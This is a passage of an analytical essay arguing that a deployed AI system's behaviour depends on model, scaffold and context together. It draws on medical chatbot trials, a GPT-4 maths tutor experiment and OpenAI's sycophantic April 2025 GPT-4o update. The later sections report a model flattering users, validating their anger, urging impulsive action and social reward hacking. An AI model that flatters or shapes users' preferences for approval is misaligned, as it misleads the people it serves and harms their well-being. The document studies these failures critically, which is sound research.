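The strong form of the model-centric reply concerns capable models with bad aims, and the trial cannot test it because nobody suspects these models of aiming to mislead patients. There is a good case for the weak form, which holds that much of what looks like a failure of interaction is a lack of skills that developers can train into the model. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, and doctors learn to ask. A better model would have asked the student when the headache began, and would have committed to an answer more often instead of offering a few possibilities, most of them wrong.

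*MedClarify* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes existing medical models as mostly built to answer in one go from whatever description they receive, and finds that diagnoses become substantially more accurate when a system identifies and asks the most informative follow-up question. But that system is built around a model, so the result supports changing the scaffold as much as changing the model.

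The best test of the scaffold's contribution comes from Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 13,917 people through the Fitbit app to discuss their real symptoms with a chatbot. Everyone talked to Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of instructions for the model. One set only restricted the model to health topics, so the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. The other four made the model interview the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used the standard questions that medical students learn, and two let the model choose its own.

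For participants who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the researchers checked whether it was among the model's top five. The interviews were on average 27.57 per cent more accurate than the user-led conversations. The standard questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

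The outcome improved when the same model was put in other surroundings, so the answer to the second counterfactual question is yes. Breda and colleagues did not retrain the model, so it could already take a medical history but did not do so unless told to. As with the almond sponge, a developer could presumably get a similar result by instead training the model to interview patients by default. For this part of the failure, saying that the model lacked the right disposition describes the same gap as saying that the scaffold lacked the right instructions.

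Users may well also like being interviewed. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that asks for context first, and participants in a blinded comparison rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. Those ratings do not measure accuracy, and neither they nor the Fitbit results show what people concluded from the conversation. Breda and colleagues scored the model's list of diagnoses, not the user's conclusion. Their study therefore bears on the 26 points that Bean and colleagues' participants lost before the model named the condition, but not on the 34 they lost afterwards.

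Getting people to accept good advice is harder, because whatever makes advice convincing can also make bad advice convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports 736 decisions that doctors made first unaided and then with a model's answer and its cited sources. When the doctor had been wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the correct answer 34 per cent of the time if no source seemed to support it and 77 per cent if one did. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 92 per cent of the time if no source seemed to support the model and 35 per cent if one did. The doctors judged whether a source was supportive, so this is weaker evidence than a trial that assigned the sources at random. But it suggests that persuasive presentation helps only when the model is reliable. If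 every participant in Bean and colleagues' trial had followed the advice the models gave about where to seek care when tested alone, over 40 per cent would still have chosen the wrong step.

### Swapping the model, and swapping the user

The trial only partly answers the other counterfactual question, whether another model in the same surroundings would have done better. People using any of the three models were worse than the control group at naming conditions and not detectably better at choosing what to do. But the models were of a similar generation, and all had enough medical knowledge to do well alone.

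Chang and colleagues compared two models that were further apart in accuracy, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama. Alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had attempted the question themselves first. Users lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, partly by leaving things out of their questions. On mathematics, they did not lower Llama's accuracy in the same way, because it made more mistakes and they sometimes caught them. This interaction effect is a problem for anyone choosing a model by its test scores, since most of GPT-4o's advantage disappeared when people used it.

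Changing the users can matter as much as changing the model. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors worked through five cases that asked how to manage a patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0 per cent on average, compared with 35.7 per cent for doctors with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 per cent, almost the same as the doctors who used it. Medical students can benefit too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one.

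People with medical training know which symptoms to report and can recognise a good suggestion, so they may avoid both losses in Bean and colleagues' trial. The comparison is loose because the tasks and scoring differed. Expertise also doesn't always help. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials with doctors. In the earlier one, which was randomised, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In the other, from 2026, AI helped doctors, but doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of such studies, likewise found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone, and called the evidence highly uncertain.

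### Newer models and real patients

Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each to act as patients. The results may have been worse than they would be in real life, because a frightened person may try harder and someone in pain knows where it hurts without checking. The results may also have been better, because every participant had a written summary of the symptoms to copy from. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, finds that real users leave out context, as the participants did, and that this can lead to misleading answers.

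A more serious limitation is that all three models date from 2024. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had retired the model in the trial and that current models were significantly better at health questions. The GP writing for Gavi answered that studies of newer models in triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain.

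Newer models seem to be good at triage when they work alone. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory cases from late 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 chose exactly the right level of urgency 77.3 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 88.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 64.7 per cent in Bean and colleagues' scenarios, but the cases were different, so the comparison only suggests an improvement. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a product designed for health questions, also using written cases and no users. Results like these raise the limit on what a patient could get from a chatbot, but they cannot show whether patients now get closer to that limit. If the model alone improved and users' answers stayed the same, the gap between them would widen.

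No one seems to have repeated the trial with members of the public using a current model and scored the decisions they reach. Ideally, the model would interview them. The closest study is a large Chinese trial that finished in July 2025. According to its registration, as listed by Syfrah (2025), the plan was for 6,360 people to read one of 48 short cases with no diagnosis to guide them, guess the cause and the urgency, and then revise their answers with either DeepSeek's models or a search engine. The researchers also tested 33 experienced doctors and the models alone on the same cases, which provides the comparison needed to measure the gap between the models' performance with and without users. The registration, last updated in November 2025, gives no results.

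## One model behind two maths tutors, and one set of instructions on three models

Bean and colleagues compared three models in nearly the same surroundings. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and changed the surroundings. At a Turkish high school, they put GPT-4 behind two maths tutors that looked identical on screen and differed only in their system prompts. Compared with students who had no AI, those who practised with one tutor did worse in a later exam, and those who practised with the other did about as well.

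### Two tutors on GPT-4

The experiment ran in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 per cent of the term's maths. In each session a teacher went over a topic at the board, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat an exam without laptops, books or notes. Each exam problem had a matching practice problem on the same concept. Practice and exam both counted towards the students' grades.

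Only the practice period differed between classes. Students in the control classes used their textbook and notes, and the others got laptops with a chat window running either the plain or the guarded tutor. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces an example of each prompt. The plain tutor's prompt contained the practice problem and told GPT-4 to help the student solve it and to follow the student's instructions carefully. The guarded tutor's prompt told GPT-4 to ask what the student had done so far, to start with as little information as possible, and never to provide the full solution. It also contained notes from the school's teachers on the correct solution, common mistakes and how to respond to them.

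In one problem, for example, students had to find the equation of a line parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student had not started, the guarded tutor was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If they said the slope was 2, it was to warn them that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

The table gives the control classes' average marks out of 100, and how far marks with each tutor were above or below them.

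| | Practice, with the tutor | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control average | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain tutor | +13.7 (48% higher) | −5.4 (17% lower) |
| Guarded tutor | +36.1 (127% higher) | −0.4 (1% lower) |

The percentages are large partly because the control marks were low. The plain tutor lowered students' exam marks by about 5 out of 100, or 3.5 in a simpler comparison that doesn't adjust for earlier grades. The estimate for the guarded tutor has a margin of error of about 2.5 marks either way, so that tutor could still have done some harm, or some good. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) therefore describes the result as "suggesting, but not establishing" that better design can reduce the harm. Comparing the two tutors directly gives stronger evidence. Exam marks were 2.8 higher with the guarded tutor, a difference that chance would rarely produce. So the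 prompt very probably changed how much students learned, even if the guarded tutor also did some harm.

### How the plain tutor did harm

GPT-4 was not very good at these problems. The researchers sent the plain tutor a common student message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the right answer 51 per cent of the time. It used a wrong method in 42 per cent of cases, and in 8 per cent it used the right method but made an arithmetic error.

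Two findings suggest that students were copying the plain tutor's answers without working through them. First, GPT-4's wrong methods lowered practice marks, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that they lowered marks on the matching exam problems. If the tutor had harmed students by teaching them wrong methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Second, arithmetic slips lowered practice marks about as much as wrong methods did, although a high school student should find a slip much easier to spot.

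The chat logs are consistent with this. In the opening session, 67 per cent of students' first messages to the plain tutor were either the pasted question or a request for the answer, and in the last session 62 per cent still were. Many users of the guarded tutor also began by pasting in the question, but by the last session their most common first message was their own attempt at an answer.

Students with the plain tutor did worse in the exam than the control students, but did not think they had done worse or learned less. They were also willing to give up about two minutes more of their exam time for the AI's help. Students with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam than the control students.

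GPT-4 does not seem to have disobeyed anybody here. Under the plain prompt, its instructions were to do what the student asked, and the students asked for answers. The school wanted them to learn, but many apparently wanted to finish the practice problems, which earned marks. Whether this counts as a failure of outcome alignment therefore depends on whose intentions are the standard. The marking scheme was also part of the context. With the same tutor, students might have copied less if practice had earned no marks, but nobody tested that.

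### Hints or supplied solutions?

Both tutors used the same chat window, so it explains none of the difference between them. The guarded prompt added both an instruction for GPT-4 to give hints instead of answers and the teachers' solutions and notes. No class received one addition without the other, so the experiment cannot directly separate their effects.

In their analysis of GPT-4's errors, Bastani and colleagues estimated that, on problems GPT-4 always got right by itself, the plain tutor would have raised practice marks by 36.2 points and the guarded tutor by 33.7. The guarded tutor's large lead in practice marks therefore seems to come entirely from problems on which GPT-4 made mistakes, which is indirect evidence that the supplied solutions were responsible for it.

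The exam results look different. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated effect on exam marks was −3.5 points for the plain tutor and +2.9 for the guarded one. This 6.4-point gap is at least as large as the 5-point gap across all problems. Giving GPT-4 the solution should make little difference when it can already find it, so the rule against giving answers probably protected students' exam marks. This is only suggestive, because neither tutor's estimated effect on these problems is clearly different from zero, and the teachers' notes on common mistakes may also have helped.

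The two changes may have depended on each other as well. A tutor whose hints point to the wrong method half the time is not much use, so the rule against giving answers may have worked only because GPT-4 also had the solutions. It probably mattered less that teachers had written the material. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 participants in which hints from ChatGPT led to somewhat larger gains than hints from human tutors in all four areas of maths, though the differences were not statistically significant. A model that can solve the problems may therefore be able to write its own notes.

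### Another model in the tutor's place

In the Turkish experiment, the same model produced different outcomes in different surroundings. No other model was tested in the same surroundings, but the error analysis supports a guess about the result. Today's leading models would rarely get these problems wrong, so with the plain prompt, such a model would probably have raised practice marks about as much as the guarded tutor did. But students could have copied its answers just as easily, so greater ability alone would probably not have removed the harm in the exam. It might have made the harm harder to see, because everyone's practice marks would have looked excellent.

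A model trained to coach students and hold back answers might have done better, even with the plain prompt. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a model Google trained further for teaching, with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Help from LearnLM was at least as effective as help from a human tutor. However, a human tutor reviewed every message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it, so this trial changed the oversight as well as the model.

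*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to changing only the model. It gave 13 AI tutors, which differed in model or settings, the same two short prompts, one for planning lessons and one for teaching. The 2,383 students in the study took practice versions of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Some spent an hour with an AI tutor, others spent an hour with an expert human tutor, and a control group watched unrelated videos. On a test taken without help, students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than the control group and, on average, by as much as students with human tutors.

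Expert tutors also compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and rated some models clearly higher than others. Yet some models with poorly rated teaching materials still produced gains equivalent to those from human tutoring. With these prompts, the choice of model seems to have affected the experts' ratings more than how much students learned in an hour.

This is compatible with the Turkish result. Control students in Turkey practised from their books, whereas the GRE control group did no practice, and Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the AI added to practising alone. The GRE students were also adults with no school marks to gain from copying. Northcutt and colleagues mention another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, in which people scored better on knowledge tests after studying and writing with AI. The harm in Turkey may well depend on students wanting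 to finish an exercise more than they want to understand it. Alp Sungu, who led the study with the two Bastanis, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering". The study covered one subject at one school and measured only short-term learning.

### Why tests of a model cannot identify a deployment

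The two maths tutors are a real example of a problem that Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary clinical services. Both services use the same model. Service A passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. Service B makes the model obtain the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When asked whether two drugs are safe together, Service A answers without further information, while Service B asks for the missing details and doesn't answer until it has them.

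Let T(M) stand for the results of every test that anyone has run on the model alone. Both services use the same M, so they share the same T(M). But they behave differently, which in the notation B = f(M, S, C) means that

f(M, S_A, C) ≠ f(M, S_B, C)

where S_A and S_B are the scaffolds of the two services. A rule for working out a service's behaviour from T(M) would have to give two different answers for the same input, so there can be no such rule. Statisticians say that a quantity is not identifiable when the available data would look the same whatever its value. Running more tests of the same kind does not help.

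The argument is valid, but it assumes that the scaffold can change behaviour and doesn't show how large the changes are. If every plausible scaffold moved a model's error rate by a tenth of a percentage point, tests of the model would still be an excellent guide. Breda and colleagues' Fitbit experiment suggests that the changes can be much larger. Similarly, two services with identical instructions but different models can behave differently, so nobody can certify a scaffold without knowing which model will run in it.

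Vishwarupe and colleagues add that evidence about the model provides "only an upper bound" for claims about deployments. If they mean that a deployed system can't behave better than the bare model, their own example contradicts them, because Service B is the more careful of the two. Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the upper bound. They want anyone who claims a model is aligned to state which model, scaffold and context the evidence came from, and to write "not measured" where there is no evidence.

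### What sixteen benchmarks leave out

Vishwarupe and colleagues wanted to find out what developers' usual tests measure, so they had two outside coders score 16 published benchmarks from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of how people and AI systems work together. Three of these aspects came from Terry and colleagues' specification, process and evaluation alignment, and the others included remembering earlier parts of a conversation and adapting to a particular user.

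All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for evaluation alignment, which the audit calls verification support. To score 2, a benchmark had to measure whether the system helps users check, criticise or understand what it produced. TruthfulQA, for instance, tests whether a model's answers are true, but not whether a reader could tell. Other benchmarks use an AI judge that explains its verdicts, but those explanations are for the people running the test. A visible chain of reasoning counted only if the benchmark tested whether it helped the user. For process alignment, one benchmark scored 1 and the other 15 scored 0.

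Realistic data do not solve this problem. WildBench takes its tasks from over a million real conversations with chatbots, then scores a single response to each task against a checklist. A model could score very well and still leave users unable to choose among its suggestions, as happened to participants in the medical advice trial.

Vishwarupe and colleagues anticipate the objection that their sample is too small. They added five prominent benchmarks to their original 11 and got the same result, which answers the worry that they had overlooked the best-known tests. But they did not choose the 16 at random, so the audit cannot rule out that some benchmark measures help with checking.

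They also consider the objection that the scoring scheme was bound to find that benchmarks neglect interaction because researchers in human-computer interaction wrote it. They accept that the scheme is not neutral and that one built from other safety research would produce a different audit. They reply that help with checking matters to safety researchers too, who study it under the name of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge. This is a reasonable defence of the topic, but it does not show that models are bad at helping people check their work, since a score of 0 means only that the benchmark did not measure it.

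### The same instructions on three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues then ran their own test, giving 15 medical, legal and technical questions to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Twelve of the questions left out details that a good answer would need. Each model answered every question under four system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. One prompt set up a plain chatbot. The others told the model to ask for missing information, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two coders scored the transcripts without knowing which prompt had produced them, and where they disagreed, the lower score stood.

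The table shows the average score for help with checking on the 12 incomplete questions, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask first | Plan first | Help with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the checking instructions, Claude got the top score on all 12 questions. The same instructions did not change GPT-4o's average score, and Llama did worse with them than as a plain chatbot.

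Nearly all of the improvement comes from changing the model and the instructions together, which is an interaction effect. Starting from GPT-4o as a plain chatbot, changing only the model to Claude adds 0.09 points and changing only the instructions adds nothing, but changing both adds 1.67 points.

Vishwarupe and colleagues present this as evidence that the gap in testing "cannot be closed at the model level", and Claude's result supports them. Testing Claude only as a plain chatbot would have suggested that it gives users little help with checking, which would have been badly wrong for a product that used the checking prompt. But GPT-4o's result equally supports the weak form of the model-centric reply. A company using GPT-4o could have switched between these four prompts without affecting this score, and would have had to change the model to improve it. On this evidence, the surroundings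 can matter a great deal, but their effect depends on the model.

As a plain chatbot, GPT-4o did more than Claude to clarify incomplete requests, scoring 0.83 against 0.25. The instructions to plan first raised Claude's score for letting users steer the process from 0 to 1.50, but raised GPT-4o's only from 0.33 to 0.42. Llama scored 0 on that measure in all 60 of its transcripts.

### How much weight the test can bear

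Each average in the table comes from only 12 transcripts, so Llama's apparent decline could be due to chance. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested the effect of the instructions on each model separately but did not formally test whether the effects differed between models. Claude's change is so much larger than GPT-4o's that such a test would very probably have confirmed the difference.

GPT-4o's score is more puzzling. The same paper includes an example conversation, from outside the blinded test, in which GPT-4o answers a question about blood pressure medication under the checking instructions. It states its confidence, lists its assumptions, suggests a blood test and explains when its advice would be wrong. The paper gives this conversation a 2. GPT-4o can apparently do what the instructions ask, so its flat 0.33 may be due more to the particular prompt and questions than to a fixed limit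 of the model. Better wording, or a form with a required field for assumptions, might have worked.

A much larger study found the same kind of interaction. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models questions from four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. One scaffold split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and combined the results. This scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on questions that test whether a model resists agreeing with the user's opinion. A formal test firmly rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all models alike.

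Gringras also gives reasons not to exaggerate the importance of scaffolds. The other two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one point, and the type of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark. Averages can hide opposite effects, as they did on the questions about agreeing with users, where the splitting scaffold changed the overall score by 0.4 points. But some of that scaffold's effect may come from the test format, because splitting the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options from the parts, and models can score quite differently on the same question with and without options.

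The models in Vishwarupe and colleagues' test also came from different generations. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 2026, and the newest model followed the instructions best. If newer models generally follow such instructions more reliably, the lack of response seen in GPT-4o may already be disappearing. A test of three models from three developers is too small to establish this. Newer models could also differ from one another in other ways, as those in Gringras's study did.

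The scaffolds in the test were only system prompts, without the tools, memory or screen design of a real product. Coders judged whether a response offered ways to check it, but no users took part, so the test did not measure whether readers caught more mistakes. Claude gave about as much help with checking on questions that were already complete, which could become tiresome and teach users to skip it. Vishwarupe and colleagues call their test a small proof of principle and propose a larger study with real participants, with measures including whether people's trust in the system matches how often it is right.

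Vishwarupe and colleagues also answer two objections to testing whole systems. One is that companies already know how their products behave because they track what users do. They reply that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company's goals, which may not be the user's. The results from the Turkish students support this reply. A company that looked at practice marks and asked the students how much they had learned would have thought the plain tutor was a success, since the harm showed up only in an exam taken without it.

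The other objection is that only tests of models are cheap and uniform enough to compare developers' work. Every product has its own prompt, tools and users, so results from one may not carry over to another. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest testing every model in a standard set of scaffolds. This would make results comparable, but because of the interaction effect, the choice of scaffold could determine which model looks best. In their data, Llama gives the most help with checking as a plain chatbot, while Claude gives the most under the checking instructions.

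## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Like the students with the plain maths tutor, people who use ChatGPT can be poor judges of whether it is helping them. OpenAI relied too heavily on their approval in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

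This behaviour is called *sycophancy*. Agreeing with people is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it ought to correct, qualify or resist. A model can tell a good baker that her cakes are good without being sycophantic, but telling her to resign tomorrow and open a bakery because she sounds excited about it would probably be sycophancy.

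### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. The earlier and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the details and also describes how the company updates its models. Towards the end of training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

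The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the candid answer 4 and the flattering one 7. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the candid answer wins by 5.8 to 5.2. If its share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 5.8 to 5.2, even though the scores from both sources are unchanged.

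OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs signal contributed is unknown.

### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

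OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. The company followed the favourable numbers instead of their impressions. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison called this decision the biggest mistake of the affair, and OpenAI also concluded that the decision was wrong.

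The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. Those ratings measure whether users liked a response, which is weak evidence of whether it was good for them.

This complicates the evidential version of the sociotechnical claim. OpenAI had tested the model in real use, but missed the problem because it measured users' approval. Staff who chatted with the model themselves before its release came closest to noticing. Testing the whole system helps only if the test measures something users would care about on reflection.

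### From users to training and back

Sycophancy may be a case of users changing the model over time. The suspected loop runs as follows:

1. People rate agreeable answers more highly than candid ones.
2. The developer trains on those ratings, so the model agrees more often.
3. Users talk to the changed model, and their ratings of it become data for the next round.
4. Meanwhile, the model's memory and longer conversations give it more of each user's opinions to agree with.

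Published data only modestly support the idea that people reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three collections of human judgments about pairs of answers. They subtracted the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which people preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and much of it came from cases where agreeing was appropriate. The result also depends a lot on whom a developer asks and how. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points among visitors to a public website that ranks chatbots, but −2.3 among annotators recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values.

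In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people used GPT-5.4-mini under one of four system prompts. Some discussed policy questions such as the four-day week, and others got feedback on emails they had written. They rated the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the two versions instructed to flatter did not get significantly better ratings than the model's default behaviour. Users may punish candour more than they reward extra flattery. Their ratings would then push a candid model towards agreement, but not towards ever more flattery.

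There is better evidence that training can amplify such a preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that scored its answers for qualities such as supportiveness. They paired each scoring guide with one that rewarded the opposite quality. The gap between the two groups of models in how often they agreed inappropriately grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers chose qualities likely to produce this effect, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is.

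Most sycophancy probably does not come from ratings, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may be more to blame than users' tastes. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, which explains why one update made an existing tendency worse but not where the tendency came from.

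OpenAI withdrew the flattering version within days and has not said whether it used ratings of that version in later training, so it is unclear whether the feedback loop was ever completed. But OpenAI did use users' approval twice in this update, first as a reward during training and then as a reason to release the result.

OpenAI said only that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, and that there was no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since tested 14 models on statements that invite agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the person making the statement raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, while somebody else's profile made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.45 points, but long conversations with personal content raised it by 1.70 to 2.55, so length alone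 does not seem to explain the increase.

### A new prompt on Sunday, the old model on Monday

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it made a quick change to ChatGPT's system prompt, which it says was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact". On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

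Neither account explains why the new prompt was not enough, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published that August, gives a general reason: prompts are easy to modify but have a "more limited impact" on a model's answers than further training does. It also says that OpenAI adjusted the prompt of the version that stayed in use.

OpenAI therefore seems to have run all four combinations of old and new model with old and new prompt. If it had published a sycophancy rate for each, the case would be a real version of the table about sealed and open surroundings. Even without those rates, the answer to both counterfactual questions seems to be yes. Another model behaved better in nearly the same surroundings, which supports the weak form of the model-centric reply, and the same model probably behaved somewhat better with another prompt.

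The effect of a prompt varies from case to case. In Naveed and Fain's study, GPT-5.4-mini answered factual questions while a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. With the default prompt, it was right 59.6 per cent of the time. Instructions to put accuracy first raised this to 81.9 per cent, and instructions to agree with the user lowered it to 8.7 per cent. These effects are large, but the model is newer than GPT-4o and may follow instructions better. In a report on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic describes some worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt largely fixed the problem, and the company planned to address it in training for later models.

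Restoring the old GPT-4o removed the faulty model but did not fix the process that had produced it. To improve that process, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. These measures directly change the organisation that decides which model people get, rather than the model or the product. Under Leveson's approach to system safety, that organisation would count as part of the system.

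### When the assistant helps to form its users' wishes

OpenAI also proposed to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This assumes that a user's later satisfaction is an independent check on the assistant. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) doubt that assumption in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Alignment research usually treats people's goals as fixed before they meet the AI, but someone who talks to the same assistant every day may come to want different things partly because of it, and may also judge it more kindly.

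Kirk and colleagues define *socioaffective alignment* as aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for the influence that the AI and its user have on each other. They call its failure *social reward hacking*, in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, but harm the user's well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. The baker who hears daily that her business plan is brilliant may sincerely give the assistant top ratings for months.

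They describe three conflicts within a person that such a relationship can intensify. People may want both comfort now and growth later. They may want help with decisions but also want the decisions to be their own. They may value an AI companion that makes them less willing to put up with the difficulties of human company. A thumbs-up is little evidence of how someone would want to resolve any of these conflicts.

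The best numbers on such relationships come from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The table shows how several factors related to people's final scores, after adjusting for their starting scores. A dash means that the researchers reported no clear relationship.

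| | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| More daily use | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Stronger tendency to become attached to people | +0.11 | – |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | – | +0.12 |
| More trust in the chatbot | – | +0.13 |

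The rows use different units, so their sizes cannot be compared. If the figures for daily use are per minute, as the study's graphs suggest, ten extra minutes a day went with about one more point of emotional dependence. That would be a large difference, but the average person used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day. The chatbot's design had small effects that depended on how much people used it. The advantages of voice faded with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

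Only the voice and topic rows come from random assignment. People chose how long to talk, so becoming lonelier may have led them to use the chatbot more. The researchers measured trust at the end of the study, so it could have been a result of dependence. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall.

Fang and colleagues published these results a month before the April update, so the results don't cover its effects. All participants used GPT-4o, so the study can't show what another model would have done. It modestly supports the causal version of the sociotechnical claim, because changing the voice and the topic changed the outcome.

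### Would a well-disposed model have flattered anyone?

A supporter of the model-centric view can argue that a well-disposed model would not flatter users even if they rewarded flattery, just as a good doctor would not prescribe antibiotics for a cold to get a better review. On this view, the users' ratings created an incentive to flatter, but the fault lay in GPT-4o's disposition to follow it.

This is a good answer for a single conversation. A thumbs-up does not immediately change a model's weights, so whether the model flatters the next person depends on the dispositions it already has. Those dispositions differ greatly between models. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a matching user profile, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, but it rose by 21.4 percentage points for GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus.

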